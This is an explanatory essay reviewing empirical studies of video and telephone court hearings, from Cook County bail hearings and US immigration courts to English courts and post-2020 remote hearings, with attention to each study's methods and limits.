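At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether somebody under arrest can go home until the trial, often on condition that they put up money, called a bond. People who can't pay stay in jail, although no court has convicted them. The Appeal's *Video Hearings* traces the first use of video in hearings to Illinois in 1972. By 2009, 57% of American pretrial services programmes used it for first appearances. A report on the website of the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs gives the usual arguments for video, which are that courts save the cost and risk of moving prisoners and that rural courts can hold hearings on time.

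Cook County, which includes Chicago, switched most of its felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television on 1 June 1999. The defendants were in the basement of the same courthouse. In *Efficiency and Cost*, Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010) analysed 645,117 bond decisions from January 1991 to December 2007. They calculated the average inflation-adjusted bond for each month, fitted a trend to the months before the switch, and checked whether later bonds departed from it.

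In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of some other event can look like the effect of the change. If a notorious crime had made Chicago's judges stricter that June, for example, bonds would have gone up with or without video. The researchers therefore looked separately at homicide and serious sexual assault cases, which judges continued to hear in person.

| Charge | Immediate change in average bond | In 1982 dollars |
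|---|---|---|
| Residential burglary | +90% | +$53,274 |
| Unarmed robbery | +86% | +$54,227 |
| Possession of a stolen vehicle | +78% | +$25,605 |
| Aggravated battery | +70% | +$73,024 |
| Non-residential burglary | +64% | +$26,592 |
| Armed robbery | +58% | +$74,699 |
| All felonies that moved to video | +51% | +$20,958 |
| Homicide and serious sexual assault (still in person) | +13%, not statistically significant | +$55,494 |

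The overall figure is lower than any of the six above it because it also covers drug cases and other charges, for which bonds presumably rose less. The researchers couldn't identify drug offences reliably enough to analyse them separately. Bonds in the televised cases stayed high for the remaining eight and a half years.

The comparison group contains under 3% of the cases, and its average bond was over $400,000, so a few large bonds can change the monthly figure a lot. Given the study's margin of error, the true change in these cases could have been anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%. A general rise in bonds might therefore explain part of the jump, but probably not all of it.

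The court files gave only the date and the charge, so the researchers couldn't allow for defendants' criminal records. They also didn't measure how many more people stayed in jail. They checked whether judges had begun setting high bonds for people they would previously have refused bail, but refusals fell by only 1%, far too little to matter.

Bowman had a stake in the result, having brought a class action against the county over these hearings in 2006. The researchers gave their findings to the lawyers on both sides on 11 December 2008. Four days later the court dismissed the case as moot because the county had agreed to return to in-person hearings. The data came from the court clerk under a subpoena and the statistical method is standard, so Bowman's role is no reason to reject the study, but a replication by other researchers would be useful. UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact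 of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* found no research on remote hearings for lesser offences, or on how remote hearings affect conditions of release other than the bail amount.

### Other explanations for the higher bonds

Chicago's system had so many faults that it is hard to blame the video link alone. The picture was black and white, sometimes flickered, and had such poor contrast that judges had trouble seeing defendants with dark skin. Defendants had to look at a monitor instead of the camera to watch the judge, so they seemed to avoid eye contact. Both faults could have changed judges' opinions of defendants, and both are easy to fix today.

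The defence also suffered. An investigator from the public defender's office spent a few seconds with each person at the holding pen and wrote their details on a chart. A lawyer who had never met the defendant then read the chart aloud in court. The monitors faced the judge and the public gallery, so the lawyer couldn't see the client, and the defendant had no private way to correct a mistake. Diamond and colleagues also suspect that people who couldn't see the judge clearly were less inclined to speak up.

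The court heard 100 to 150 cases a day, at about thirty seconds each. At that pace, a judge has little to go on besides the charge, the chart and a glance at the defendant, so a bad picture may do more harm than it would in a longer hearing. Law students timed these hearings during the lawsuit, years after the switch to video, so their figure can't show whether video shortened them.

In the last months of 1998, not long before the switch to video, the county also moved bail hearings from police courts around the city to a single courthouse. In the old courts, public defenders had handled a dozen or more cases a day, and relatives could attend more easily. The move is unlikely to explain a sudden jump the following June. But the statistical model allowed for only one break, in June 1999, so its estimate of the effect of video may include some of the effects of centralisation.

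An experiment that Diamond and colleagues describe suggests that a lawyer's preparation matters in remote hearings. Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway gave lawyers to a random selection of defendants, all of whom attended their bail reviews by two-way video. Those with lawyers were more likely to have their bail reduced or to be released without paying. The lawyers had interviewed their clients thoroughly beforehand, and it isn't clear whether the extra information or the advocacy made the difference.

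Illinois has since abolished money bonds, and judges now decide whether to detain someone. In spring 2025 the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), an advocacy group, sent more than 50 volunteers to watch these hearings in Chicago. They saw judges take longer than under the old system, but give less attention to individual circumstances than when the reform began. Thirty seconds is too short for a hearing, but more time doesn't by itself make a judge look closely at the person.

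### Detained immigrants and the right to ask

One morning in October 2019, 15 women in a Mississippi detention centre appeared on a television in a New York immigration court some 1,300 miles away. Reddan (2019), in *Immigration Courts' Video Evolution Stirs Due Process Fears*, reports that the court was opening their asylum cases and setting their next hearing dates. Many people in detention decide at such preliminary hearings whether to fight deportation at all.

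Since 1996, American law has allowed deportation hearings to take place by video without the person's consent. The immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and people facing deportation can have a lawyer only if they pay for one or find one who will work for free. A judge first decides whether the government has legal grounds for deportation. If it does, the person can apply for relief, such as asylum, which would let them stay. They can also ask for voluntary departure, which means leaving at their own expense but avoiding some of the bars on returning that follow a removal order. The judge issues a removal order against anyone who asks for neither.

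Eagly (2015), in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, compared 153,835 cases that ended in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, all involving adults who were detained throughout. Judges heard about a quarter of them by video. The format depended mainly on where the detention centre was and whether the courtroom had the equipment, so it wasn't random, but it wasn't determined by the merits of the case either. Courts assigned cases to judges in rotation.

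Detention centres differ in other ways, such as how many immigration lawyers work nearby. Eagly therefore repeated the analysis in eight courts that had each decided at least 1,000 cases by video and at least 1,000 in person (59,525 cases in all).

| | All courts, in person | All courts, video | Eight courts, in person | Eight courts, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a lawyer | 18% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
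| Applied for relief | 10% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Asked only for voluntary departure | 25% | 24% | 25% | 19% |
| Won relief, among those who applied | 40% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Received a removal order | 80% | 83% | 83% | 88% |

Eagly then used a regression to control for the judge, the type of charge, the region the person came from, the year and whether they had a lawyer. In the eight courts, the gap in success rates was no longer statistically significant, but the gap in applications remained. The model predicted that 8.6% of people with in-person hearings would apply for relief, compared with 4.5% of those with video hearings, and that 15.0% of the in-person group would have a lawyer, compared with 11.2% of the video group. Press accounts tend to say that people in person were 90% more likely to apply, which is correct but amounts to about four more people in every hundred.

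### How equal success rates can hide a difference

Eagly calls this result a paradox because judges deported people on video more often but didn't refuse their applications at a higher rate. Across all courts, about 100 of every 1,000 people heard in person apply for relief and 40 win, while about 70 of every 1,000 heard by video apply and 28 win. The success rate is 40% in both formats, but 12 fewer people per 1,000 get to stay by video. Video led to about 30 more removal orders per 1,000 people, and most of the other 18 were presumably people who would otherwise have got voluntary departure. They would have had to leave either way, but voluntary departure would have given them a better chance of returning legally.

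An organisation that compares its telephone and video reviews only by their reversal rates risks making the same mistake. It would also need to compare how many people asked for a review in each format and how many gave up before it was complete.

Equal success rates don't prove that judges were equally fair, as Eagly acknowledges. Suppose that the 30 people who didn't apply by video all had hopeless cases. The remaining 70 applications would then include all 40 good ones, and fair judges would grant 57% of the 70. If judges granted only 40%, they turned down 12 people who would have won in person. But if the missing 30 were a random mix of strong and weak cases, fair judges would grant 40%. The court records don't show which is closer to the truth, because nobody assessed the claims that people never made.

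### Why people on video ask for less

Eagly visited courts and detention centres and interviewed 49 people who knew the system. Some of the reasons they gave were practical. A lawyer in the courtroom can't talk confidentially with a client on a public screen, and the interpreter is usually with the judge, not the person who needs it. Relatives can't sit in the room because detention centres exclude the public. Eagly also found that people on video had to post their applications for relief before the hearing instead of handing them over in court, according to *The Impact of Video Proceedings on Fairness and Access to Justice* (Bannon and Adelstein, 2020).

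Other reasons concerned how the hearing felt. One immigration judge told Eagly that people in the video room saw "a big, disembodied head on the television" and sometimes didn't grasp that they were in court. Florida saw a similar problem with children. It let courts hold juvenile detention hearings by video from 1999 until its Supreme Court withdrew the rule in 2001. The justices noted that in far too many cases the child had to ask the public defender afterwards whether they were going home.

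Immigration officials restricted contact with detainees, so Eagly couldn't ask them why they hadn't applied. The explanations come from lawyers, judges and Eagly's own observation. They are probably right about the practical obstacles but less certain about what the detainees were thinking.

The records contain other signs that people on video contested their cases less. Their cases took 17 days on average, compared with 29 in person, which a court administrator who saw only those times might mistake for efficiency. Of the video cases, 8% included a full hearing on the merits, compared with 14% in person. When judges postponed a case so that the person could look for a lawyer, 29% of people on video found one, compared with 36% in person.

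Few people switched from the default video format to an in-person hearing. Requests to switch fell from 1,227 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, and judges ordered only about 102 in-person hearings a year. Several lawyers told Eagly that they had stopped asking after a judge refused. An option to request another format may therefore be of little use if reviewers rarely grant the requests.

### When the judge sees somebody differently

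Some evidence does suggest that video changes judgment. A 2008 study by Frank and Edward Walsh found that, in asylum decisions from 2004 and 2005, people who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to win asylum as people who appeared by video. But most hearings were in person, and as Diamond and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how cases ended up on video. If courts then used video mainly for people in detention, as they did in Eagly's data, the study partly compared detained people with people at liberty, who can more easily find a lawyer and gather evidence whatever the format of the hearing. Eagly avoided this problem by comparing detained people only with each other, and the difference in success rates largely disappeared.

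Better evidence comes from judges who saw the same person by video and in person. Bannon and Adelstein cite a 2017 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that judges in three of the six courts it surveyed had changed their view of somebody's credibility after a hearing in person. One judge had been ready to refuse asylum after a video hearing with poor sound, but granted it after meeting the person, when the interpreting was better and the facts were clearer. Another hadn't noticed on video that a person had a cognitive disability, which was obvious face to face. These are anecdotes, and better sound might have been enough in the asylum case. The missed disability is harder to blame on a technical fault, because the judge didn't know there was anything to look for.

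Experiments with mock trials give mixed results. In one, children gave evidence in person or by closed-circuit television, and mock jurors rated those on television as less honest and less accurate. Jurors were also slightly less likely to convict the accused adult when the child appeared on television, but the difference was no longer significant after they deliberated. Jurors may wonder why a child isn't in the room, which wouldn't apply to a detained adult whose court always uses video.

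None of this shows that judges who prefer to meet people read them more accurately. *Virtually Incredible* (Bradley and Farber, 2022) questions how much weight demeanour deserves when a judge assesses an asylum seeker by video. According to Eagly, training for new immigration judges stresses inconsistencies in a person's account over the person's behaviour. Judges also often rule on a point of law or on documents, and video should matter less in those cases. This may be why most of the lawyers Eagly interviewed disliked video but couldn't name a claim they had lost because of it. However, those lawyers only knew about people who had a lawyer.

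### The English Virtual Court pilot

In May 2009 the Ministry of Justice began a year-long pilot in England in which defendants had their first court hearing by video from the police station where they were charged. Terry, Johnson and Thompson (2010), in *Virtual Court pilot Outcome evaluation*, compared 1,592 London cases from January to April 2010 with cases in the rest of London. They used only those four months because defendants had previously had to consent, and those who agreed might have been unusual.

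Defendants on video pleaded guilty more often and received custodial sentences more often. Fewer of them had a lawyer, even though the pilot offered everyone legal aid regardless of income. Some magistrates and judges thought that defendants took video hearings less seriously and that it was harder to assert the court's authority.

Like Eagly's findings, the guilty pleas and missing lawyers suggest that defendants participated less. The higher rate of custodial sentences may partly result from the guilty pleas rather than from harsher judgment, because a court can sentence someone only after a conviction. The *Justice Online Wiki*, a research collection from the University of Exeter's Evidence-Based Justice Lab, also reports some evidence that people plead guilty more readily when they appear remotely.

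This study is weaker than either of the American ones. The evaluators could not adjust for differences between defendants, except by leaving out under-18s. Police stations also chose which cases to send, and the share of adult cases sent ranged from 3% at one station to 23% at another. If officers preferred simple cases with strong evidence, those cases would have produced more guilty pleas whether they were heard by video or in person.

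The pilot also made the process much faster. In the pilot, 57% of defendants had their hearing on the day of the charge, against 12% elsewhere, so they had less time to think or to find a solicitor. This speed, rather than the use of video, might explain some of the guilty pleas. Hearings had fixed slots of 15 minutes, longer than hearings in Chicago, but some magistrates still worried about "hasty justice".

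Only 1% of defendants failed to turn up for their first hearing, compared with 5% elsewhere, so the police had fewer people to track down. But the pilot cost more than it saved. The minister, Jonathan Djanogly, said it had shown the process could work and extended the pilot to March 2011, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government to press on with virtual courts*.

### Remote immigration hearings since 2022

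Video is now routine in American immigration courts. GAO's *Immigration Courts* (July 2026) counts nearly 6 million hearings in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, of which 37% were remote, meaning that the judge, the person facing deportation or both were outside the courtroom. Remote hearings rose by almost 50% over the period, but in-person hearings grew much faster as the courts recovered from the pandemic.

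People in detention still mostly appear remotely, at about 73% of their 731,000 hearings, compared with 32% for everyone else. The share was 76% for merits hearings, where the judge hears testimony and decides whether the person can stay. Immigration courts originally held merits hearings in person and used video only for preliminary steps.

Immigration judges have almost complete freedom to decide whether hearings are remote or in person. The Justice Department's immigration court office issued guidance in August 2022 on how to handle requests to appear remotely, but withdrew it in March 2025, calling it unhelpful and an infringement of judges' independence. A 2020 policy that sets no specific criteria now applies. Practice varies a good deal. One lawyer told GAO that two judges at the same court had different rules about when lawyers must attend in person.

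Judges and lawyers broadly favoured remote hearings. They said that these save people long journeys, let lawyers take clients in other states and let judges with spare time help overloaded courts. In one hearing that GAO watched, a person in Alaska appeared before a court in Tacoma, Washington, and learned that the case belonged to another judge. Travelling there in person would have been an expensive waste. The main technical complaint was that remote hearings can't use simultaneous interpreting. Everybody has to pause after each statement, so a hearing can take two or three times as long. About 2 million of the remote hearings involved people who didn't speak English.

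These are the views of court professionals. GAO conducted 12 interviews: six with judges, four with government lawyers, one with members of the judges' association and one with lawyers for immigrants. It didn't interview anybody who had faced deportation. Many of the advantages apply mainly to people at liberty, who can save a day's drive by joining from home, whereas people in detention just go to another room in the same building. Research on remote hearings for people at liberty has often found smaller harms, or none. *Featured Issue*, a statement by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, recommends holding virtual hearings only when the person asks for them and holding merits hearings in person.

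GAO doesn't compare the outcomes of remote and in-person hearings. In 2017 it recommended that the immigration courts use their own data to find out whether remote hearings affect results, but they have not done so. Officials looked at appeals instead, and found that fewer than 1% of those filed in 2019 and 2020 included a complaint about the hearing format.

Appeals are a poor way to detect the harm that Eagly found, because a person who never applied for asylum has no refusal to appeal and may not realise that the video link contributed to their not applying. In Eagly's data, 3.3% of people ordered removed after video hearings appealed, compared with 4.3% of those ordered removed after hearings in person.

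About 88% of hearings for detained people in Houston were remote, compared with 35% in Miami, and both courts held many thousands of these hearings. Researchers could use the courts' records to do a better study, repeating Eagly's comparison for hearings held with modern equipment and counting how many people filed applications and had lawyers, as well as what judges decided.

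## Court hearings by video since 2020

Defendants in Cook County appeared from a courthouse basement, and detained immigrants still appear from a room in the detention centre. Since the pandemic, many other people have joined court hearings from home or work, through Zoom or Webex on their own phones or laptops. Findings on these newer hearings differ. Civil litigants in Indiana mostly liked them, but family litigants in Utah were less likely to feel fairly treated. Traffic courts in Arkansas dismissed fewer charges by video, while the Crown Court, which hears the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, reached much the same verdicts by video as in person.

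One reason is that the researchers didn't all measure the same thing. Suppose a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, and the tenant says the money went to the landlord's old bank account. The outcome is whatever the court orders. The order is accurate if it fits the facts and the law, which here depends on where the money went. Felt fairness is the tenant's opinion of the hearing, such as whether the judge listened. A tenant who wrongly loses may still think the judge listened.

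*Litigant Empowerment Through Choice* (LaGratta, Danser and Greiner, 2024) reported on a randomised trial in Utah at its halfway point. *Accessing Justice with Zoom* (Quintanilla, Hugenberg and colleagues) surveyed people in Indiana's civil courts in 2022. Both studies focused mainly on how litigants experienced their hearings. *Judging at a Distance* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2026) relied mainly on court records to study traffic cases in Arkansas. *The impact of remote hearings on the Crown Court* (Briscoe, Rose and Pehkonen, 2023), a UK Ministry of Justice study, also relied mainly on court records.

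| Study | Who was remote | Who decided the format | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, LaGratta and colleagues | Family litigants, mostly without lawyers | The case number, so in effect chance | Felt fairness, attendance, length of cases | 84% felt fairly treated in person, 65% remotely. Little early difference in attendance or timing |
| Indiana, Quintanilla and colleagues | 563 of 1,878 civil litigants without lawyers | Usually the court, though litigants could ask to switch | Felt fairness, stress, satisfaction, evictions | Remote defendants were less stressed and more satisfied. Fewer evictions followed remote hearings |
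| Arkansas, Hemrajani and Hobert | People with traffic tickets | Mostly the courts, because of the pandemic | Whether the court dismissed the charge | Fewer dismissals by video, with a smaller gap when litigants had the same technology |
| Crown Court, Briscoe and colleagues | At least one participant, who could be anybody | The judge | Length of hearings, pleas, verdicts | 23.6 minutes remotely, 29.5 in person. Similar pleas and verdicts |

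### The Utah trial

The state court in Salt Lake County has a separate calendar for divorce and custody cases in which most people have no lawyer. In the trial, the case number determined whether a hearing took place in the courtroom or by video. Neither the parties nor the staff could influence the number, so the two groups should have been alike in everything except the format. The other three studies lack this advantage. When judges choose the format, they may well keep the difficult cases in the courtroom, which would make remote hearings look better than they are.

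Video did not improve attendance in the early data, although the researchers had expected it to because nobody had to travel or take a day off. The person who had brought the case missed about 30% of hearings in both formats, and the other party missed 37–38%. Cases also took about as long to finish in both formats.

The fairness figures come from a short survey that asked, "Did the court treat you fairly today?" About 60 people answered in each group, roughly one in five of those the researchers approached. About 50 of 60 people in the courtroom said they were treated fairly, compared with about 39 of 60 on video. With groups this small, the real gap could be anywhere from about 4 to about 34 percentage points.

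Random assignment also protects this comparison less well than it protects the attendance figures, because litigants chose whether to answer the survey and four in five didn't. People in the courtroom answered on an iPad at the back of the room as they left, while people on video got an email afterwards. Somebody standing a few yards from the commissioner who just heard their case may be more polite than somebody at home. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good part of it.

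The comments are perhaps more useful than the percentages. One remote litigant wrote that the connection had frozen several times. Another had been on the line for more than an hour and a half without knowing what was going on. A third said that the commissioner asked questions without indicating who should answer, then treated an answer as speaking out of turn. Several wanted a chance to speak. A court could fix most of these problems while keeping hearings remote.

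LaGratta and colleagues had survey data up to September 2023. In its 2023 notice *Evaluating the Impact of Virtual Proceedings in Family Law Matters*, the trial's funder, the State Justice Institute, expected final results in 2024. The trial ended in 2025, but the researchers are still analysing the data, according to *How hearing mediums impact family law cases*, a summary by the National Center for State Courts. The summary repeats the interim figures of 84% and 65%, which could still change.

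### Why litigants in Indiana were happier

Quintanilla and colleagues also expected people without lawyers to think worse of the court after remote hearings. They recruited 58 judges in 12 counties and sent a survey by text message and email to more than 20,000 people shortly after their hearings. They offered $15 for completing it, and about 10% did. Of the 1,878 respondents without lawyers, 46% were in eviction cases, 31% in small claims or debt cases and 23% in family cases.

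Defendants, who were mostly tenants, debtors and former partners, found remote hearings less stressful and were more likely to call the experience convenient (78%, against 60% in person). Defendants whose cases were over rated their satisfaction with the result at 4.77 out of 6 after a remote hearing and 4.35 after one in person, although similar shares of the two groups felt that they had won (59% remote and 58% in person).

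Differences in how people rated the judge were much smaller. On a scale that combined six questions, such as whether the judge had shown respect, defendants gave an average of 4.75 in person and 4.87 remotely, while plaintiffs gave 4.99 in person and 4.89 remotely. Remote hearings therefore narrowed the gap between the two sides from 0.24 points to 0.02, but changed neither side's rating much. The narrowing just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on this scale and passed it on two related ones.

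Indiana's survey has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Utah's. The researchers contacted everybody in the same way, whatever the format of their hearing, and received about fifteen times as many answers as in Utah. But people weren't randomly assigned to remote or in-person hearings. Some courts had kept most hearings online while others had returned to the courtroom, and the judges had volunteered for the study. A judge who still used Zoom in late 2022 probably liked it and knew how to run it.

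More of the people in Indiana had also got the format they wanted. Among remote litigants, 74% said that before the hearing they had wanted to appear remotely, and the same share would choose it again. In Utah, 44% of litigants randomly assigned to video said they would have preferred the courtroom, and 41% of in-person litigants would have preferred video. People who dislike video are likely to rate it badly, so an average over willing and unwilling participants will tend to be lower than an average over mostly willing ones.

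Preferences in Indiana followed the same pattern in family, eviction and debt cases, so the kind of case probably isn't the main explanation. It could still matter, since a custody dispute is more personal than a debt.

Most people in both studies had only one hearing to judge, and their answers may depend on what they had to compare it with. *Do Remote Hearings Help or Hurt Access to Justice* describes a survey that asked court users how open and honest they could be with the judge. People who had attended both ways gave almost the same score to each (4.24 in person and 4.26 by video). Those who had attended only by video gave it 4.41. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of the enthusiasm for video comes from people who have never attended in person.

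### Breakout rooms and evictions

Quintanilla and colleagues also examined the outcomes of 389 eviction cases linked to the survey, which law students recorded from the court orders rather than from litigants' memories. Courts ordered an eviction in 66% of the cases with in-person hearings and 44% of those with remote hearings. Settlements made up 4% of the judgments after in-person hearings and 22% after remote ones.

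That is a big difference for a tenant, but only 72 of the 389 hearings were remote, so the true gap could be as small as 9 points or as large as 36. The most likely reason is that some of the courts used Zoom's breakout rooms, which are private side meetings, to put tenants in touch with legal aid lawyers for brief advice or to hold a mediation with the landlord on the spot. The researchers say they can't be certain that this caused the extra settlements. If it did, a court could probably get some of the same benefit in person by putting a lawyer and a mediator in the corridor outside the courtroom.

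LaGratta and colleagues make a similar point about satisfaction, noting that the Indiana courts had adapted their procedures to video instead of copying the old ones. They also cite research published by Michele Statz in 2022, which found that litigants in rural areas strongly preferred to attend in person, perhaps because the judges there actively helped people without lawyers. In both places, people seem to have liked the format in which they got help.

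### When the two sides have different equipment

In Indiana, most people without a lawyer joined their remote hearing on a smartphone, while lawyers generally used laptops or desktop computers. In an earlier phase of the research, Quintanilla and colleagues watched more than 500 online hearings in March and April 2021. Most litigants had dialled in with sound only, so they could neither see the court nor be seen, while the lawyers on the other side used full video. Landlords have a lawyer in 70% of Indiana's eviction cases and tenants in 1%. Tenants without a lawyer were already at a disadvantage in a courtroom, and joining by telephone added to it.

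Technical problems affected about 10% of remote hearings in the 2022 survey. That was fewer than the researchers expected, but the people affected said the problems had damaged their hearings. The survey reached very few people who struggle with English, and only five people completed it in Spanish. It therefore provides almost no evidence about interpreted hearings, where remote immigration courts have had a lot of trouble.

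Hemrajani and Hobert provide the best evidence that unequal equipment can change a decision. They collected every traffic case that three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas, heard in 2020, and found that courts were less likely to dismiss a charge when the hearing was by videoconference. The gap narrowed when litigants all used the same technology.

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024), an earlier article on the same county's courts, reports that first hearings in Little Rock lasted between 22 seconds and about five and a half minutes, with a median of roughly one minute. The judge generally accepts the police officer's account at this stage, and anyone who denies the charge can go to trial. But the judge can drop a minor charge, for instance because the driver has a clean record. Courts dismissed about 22% of the charges that reached a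 first hearing. A driver who takes twenty seconds to unmute in a one-minute video hearing has a third less time to mention a clean record.

The pandemic largely determined whether hearings were held by video, although drivers may have had some influence. The City of Little Rock's *Virtual Traffic Court to Begin Immediately* (2020) told people with tickets in May 2020 to contact the court to get on its "cyber-docket". In June the city announced that the court would not resume in-person hearings before September. If the more organised drivers were the ones who got in touch, one might expect video hearings to produce more dismissals, not fewer. But the pandemic may also have changed which drivers the police stopped and what they charged them with.

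To separate the effect of the technology from everything else that happened in 2020, Hemrajani and Hobert used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose, with invented figures, that two courts both hear cases by video. In the spring, court A dismisses 15% of charges and court B dismisses 20%. Court A then puts all its litigants on the same technology, while court B changes nothing. By the summer, A dismisses 21% and B dismisses 22%. A's rate rose six points, but B's rose two points with no change in technology, so something else must have pushed both rates up. The estimated effect of equal technology is the difference, four points.

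The method accounts for A and B starting from different levels, and for anything that affected both equally, such as a lockdown. It assumes that A would have followed the same path as B without the technology. If the police in A's town had stopped writing tickets for serious offences that summer and the police in B's town had not, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting difference to the technology. Such local differences were plausible in 2020. The journal published a corrigendum to *Judging at a Distance* (2026) in April 2026, two months after the article, so readers who need exact figures will want the corrected version.

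Even so, the narrowing of the gap helps explain why it existed. Giving all the litigants the same technology shouldn't have helped much if judges just had less sympathy for people on a screen. A review of the research, *Empathy and Remote Legal Proceedings*, found no firm evidence so far that remoteness in itself makes decision-makers less empathetic. Judges may instead give more benefit of the doubt to a driver they hear clearly than to one on a bad connection.

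Many reviews of automated decisions involve a similar inequality, even when only two people are on the line. A caller to HMRC had a telephone, while the person who answered might have had the travel record, payroll data and previous letters on a screen. Sending the caller those documents beforehand would reduce the inequality more than adding a camera.

Results from California seem at first to contradict those from Arkansas. *Pandemic Policymaking and Changed Outcomes in Criminal Courts*, a study by the Public Policy Institute of California, found that conviction rates fell in counties with a remote hearing policy, and that courts sent fewer people to jail for misdemeanours. However, the researchers looked at whether a policy was in force, not whether each defendant appeared by video. Some counties made remote hearings the default, while others required people to request them. The figures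 also seem to count convictions within six months of an arrest, and many courts were working slowly, so delays may explain part of the fall in conviction rates.

### Who was on the link in the Crown Court?

The Ministry of Justice had over 781,000 records of hearings between January 2020 and March 2022, far more data than the other researchers had. Judges decided which hearings would be remote, so simply comparing remote hearings with in-person ones would have been unfair. Briscoe and colleagues instead used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each hearing was to be remote from factors such as the offence, the court, the defendant's characteristics and whether the defendant was in custody, then compared each remote hearing with in-person hearings that had been about equally likely to be remote.

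Pleas and verdicts were very similar in cases with a remote plea hearing and in the matched cases. Defendants pleaded guilty at or before the plea hearing in 52.2% of the remote cases and 52.4% of the matched cases. Among those who pleaded not guilty, courts convicted 67.5% in the remote cases and 69.1% in the matched cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Late guilty pleas were slightly more common after a remote plea hearing (24.1% against 22.8%). The researchers thought this might reflect which cases judges chose to hear remotely.

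The definition of "remote" is a problem. A hearing counted as remote if any participant joined by telephone or video, and the researchers identified these hearings from notes made when the court planned them, not from records of who appeared. A hearing could therefore count as remote because the prosecutor dialled in from another city, even if the defendant was in the courtroom with the judge.

In *Digital justice*, an article for the campaign group Transform Justice, Gibbs (2023) argues that the study therefore can't settle whether appearing on screen harms a defendant. The earlier English studies that found worse outcomes, including the Virtual Court pilot, looked at defendants on video in magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious cases. If most of the people on the link in the Crown Court were lawyers, there may have been no effect for the study to detect.

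An effect on defendants who appear on screen could disappear in the average for all remote cases. If defendants were on screen in one remote case in ten, and this made them five percentage points more likely to plead guilty, the guilty-plea rate for all remote cases would rise by only half a point. A judge who wants to let a barrister join from home can take reassurance from the study, but it is weak evidence about a defendant who is alone in a prison video room.

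The time saving it reports is also small for a typical hearing. Remote hearings were about six minutes shorter on average, but the median was 16 minutes against 17. Most of the average difference comes from the longest hearings. About 4.1% of the matched in-person hearings lasted more than 100 minutes, compared with 1.6% of the remote ones. Judges may have kept hearings they expected to be long in the courtroom, for reasons the matching couldn't capture. The total hearing time for a case was not significantly different, at 4 hours 15 minutes with a remote plea hearing and 4 hours 21 minutes without.

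The recorded times leave out hearings that never properly started and the work of setting up a link. Staff who schedule Crown Court hearings said courts adjourned about 5% of remote hearings on average because of technical faults, although two-thirds of the courts reported none. Gibbs asks whether a hearing six minutes shorter is better if the defendant leaves without understanding it.

Remote hearings in Texas took 34% longer on average, with technical difficulties a major reason, according to StateTech's *Report Remote Court Hearings Expand Justice System Access* (2022), which drew on time logs from judges in eight counties. But David Slayton, the state's former court administrator, told NCSC that hearings had often run longer because more litigants took part and fewer lost by default. If he is right, the extra time was a good sign, while the shorter video cases of detained immigrants in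 Eagly's data were probably a bad one. The length of a review therefore doesn't show its quality without information on how the time was used.

### What the results say about accuracy

Like the researchers who studied bail and deportation hearings, none of the four teams checked whether the courts had decided correctly.

Video and in-person hearings can have similar outcomes but differ in accuracy. Suppose 100 Crown Court defendants deny the charge in each format, and 70 in each group are in fact guilty. In person, the court convicts 67 of the guilty defendants and one innocent one. By video, it convicts 62 guilty defendants and six innocent ones. The conviction rate is 68% in both formats, so comparing the rates would not reveal the difference in accuracy.

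If two drivers with the same record and the same charge get different results because one had a bad connection, at least one of the results must be questionable. But the judge might have been too harsh by video or too lenient in the courtroom, so the difference doesn't show which format is more accurate. Hemrajani and Hobert had already found that traffic judges became less generous as a session went on, with the estimated chance of dismissal falling from around 30% at the start to under 18% at the end. Presumably the later drivers were no guiltier, so the courtroom isn't a reliable standard for judging video.

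The eviction figures from Indiana have the same limitation. A settlement that lets a tenant stay may be better for everyone than an eviction, but some of the landlords who settled may have had a sound case.

How fair a hearing feels to litigants is a poor measure of its accuracy, because they often don't know how well they are doing. Among Indiana plaintiffs with unfinished cases, 74% expected to win after a remote hearing, compared with 88% after one in person. Among plaintiffs whose cases were over, 88% of the remote group and 85% of the in-person group felt they had won. The finished and unfinished cases involved different people, so the comparison is rough, but video seems to have made plaintiffs more pessimistic than the results justified.

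Perceived fairness still matters. LaGratta and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to obey its orders and to appear at their next hearing. The evidence on how fair remote hearings feel is mixed. People who want a remote hearing and get help during it tend to rate it at least as highly as a courtroom hearing, while people whom a court puts on video without asking, and who then struggle to get a chance to speak, rate it lower.

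Some complaints about fairness are also complaints about accuracy. When a Utah litigant writes that the commissioner never let them explain their side, the commissioner may have decided without a fact that only the litigant knew. By contrast, a litigant who found the hearing unfair because the judge seemed cold may still have received the right decision.

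## Telephone hearings in Social Security and Medicare appeals

Hearings in two American benefits systems, Social Security and Medicare, are normally held by telephone, and a claimant who wants to meet the judge has to take steps to arrange it. Most researchers who studied the courts, by contrast, treated the courtroom as the normal place for a hearing. Social Security's administrative law judges (ALJs) decide whether people are too disabled to work. Medicare's decide whether the programme or one of its insurers should have paid for care, and they can hear disputes like those over nH Predict.

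### Four ways to appear before a Social Security judge

A person whose application for disability benefits is denied can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review by the agency's Appeals Council, and can then sue. At the other stages officials mostly work from documents, so the hearing is usually the claimant's only chance to talk to a person who can change the result. The Social Security Administration completed 395,000 hearings in fiscal 2025, and cases took 284 days on average.

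Before the pandemic the agency held hearings in person or by video link from its own offices, and used the telephone only in limited circumstances. It switched to the telephone in March 2020 and later made remote hearings permanent. The Social Security Administration's *Setting the Manner of Appearance of Parties and Witnesses at Hearings* (2024), a rule in force since 23 November 2024, provides four formats:

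| Format | Where the claimant is | What the claimant can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Any private place, on a telephone | Object in writing within 30 days of the agency's notice |
| Agency video | A Social Security office, on the agency's equipment | Object in the same way |
| Online video | Any private place, on their own device | Nothing happens unless they agree, and they can withdraw until the hearing starts |
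| In person | A hearing office | They can't object |

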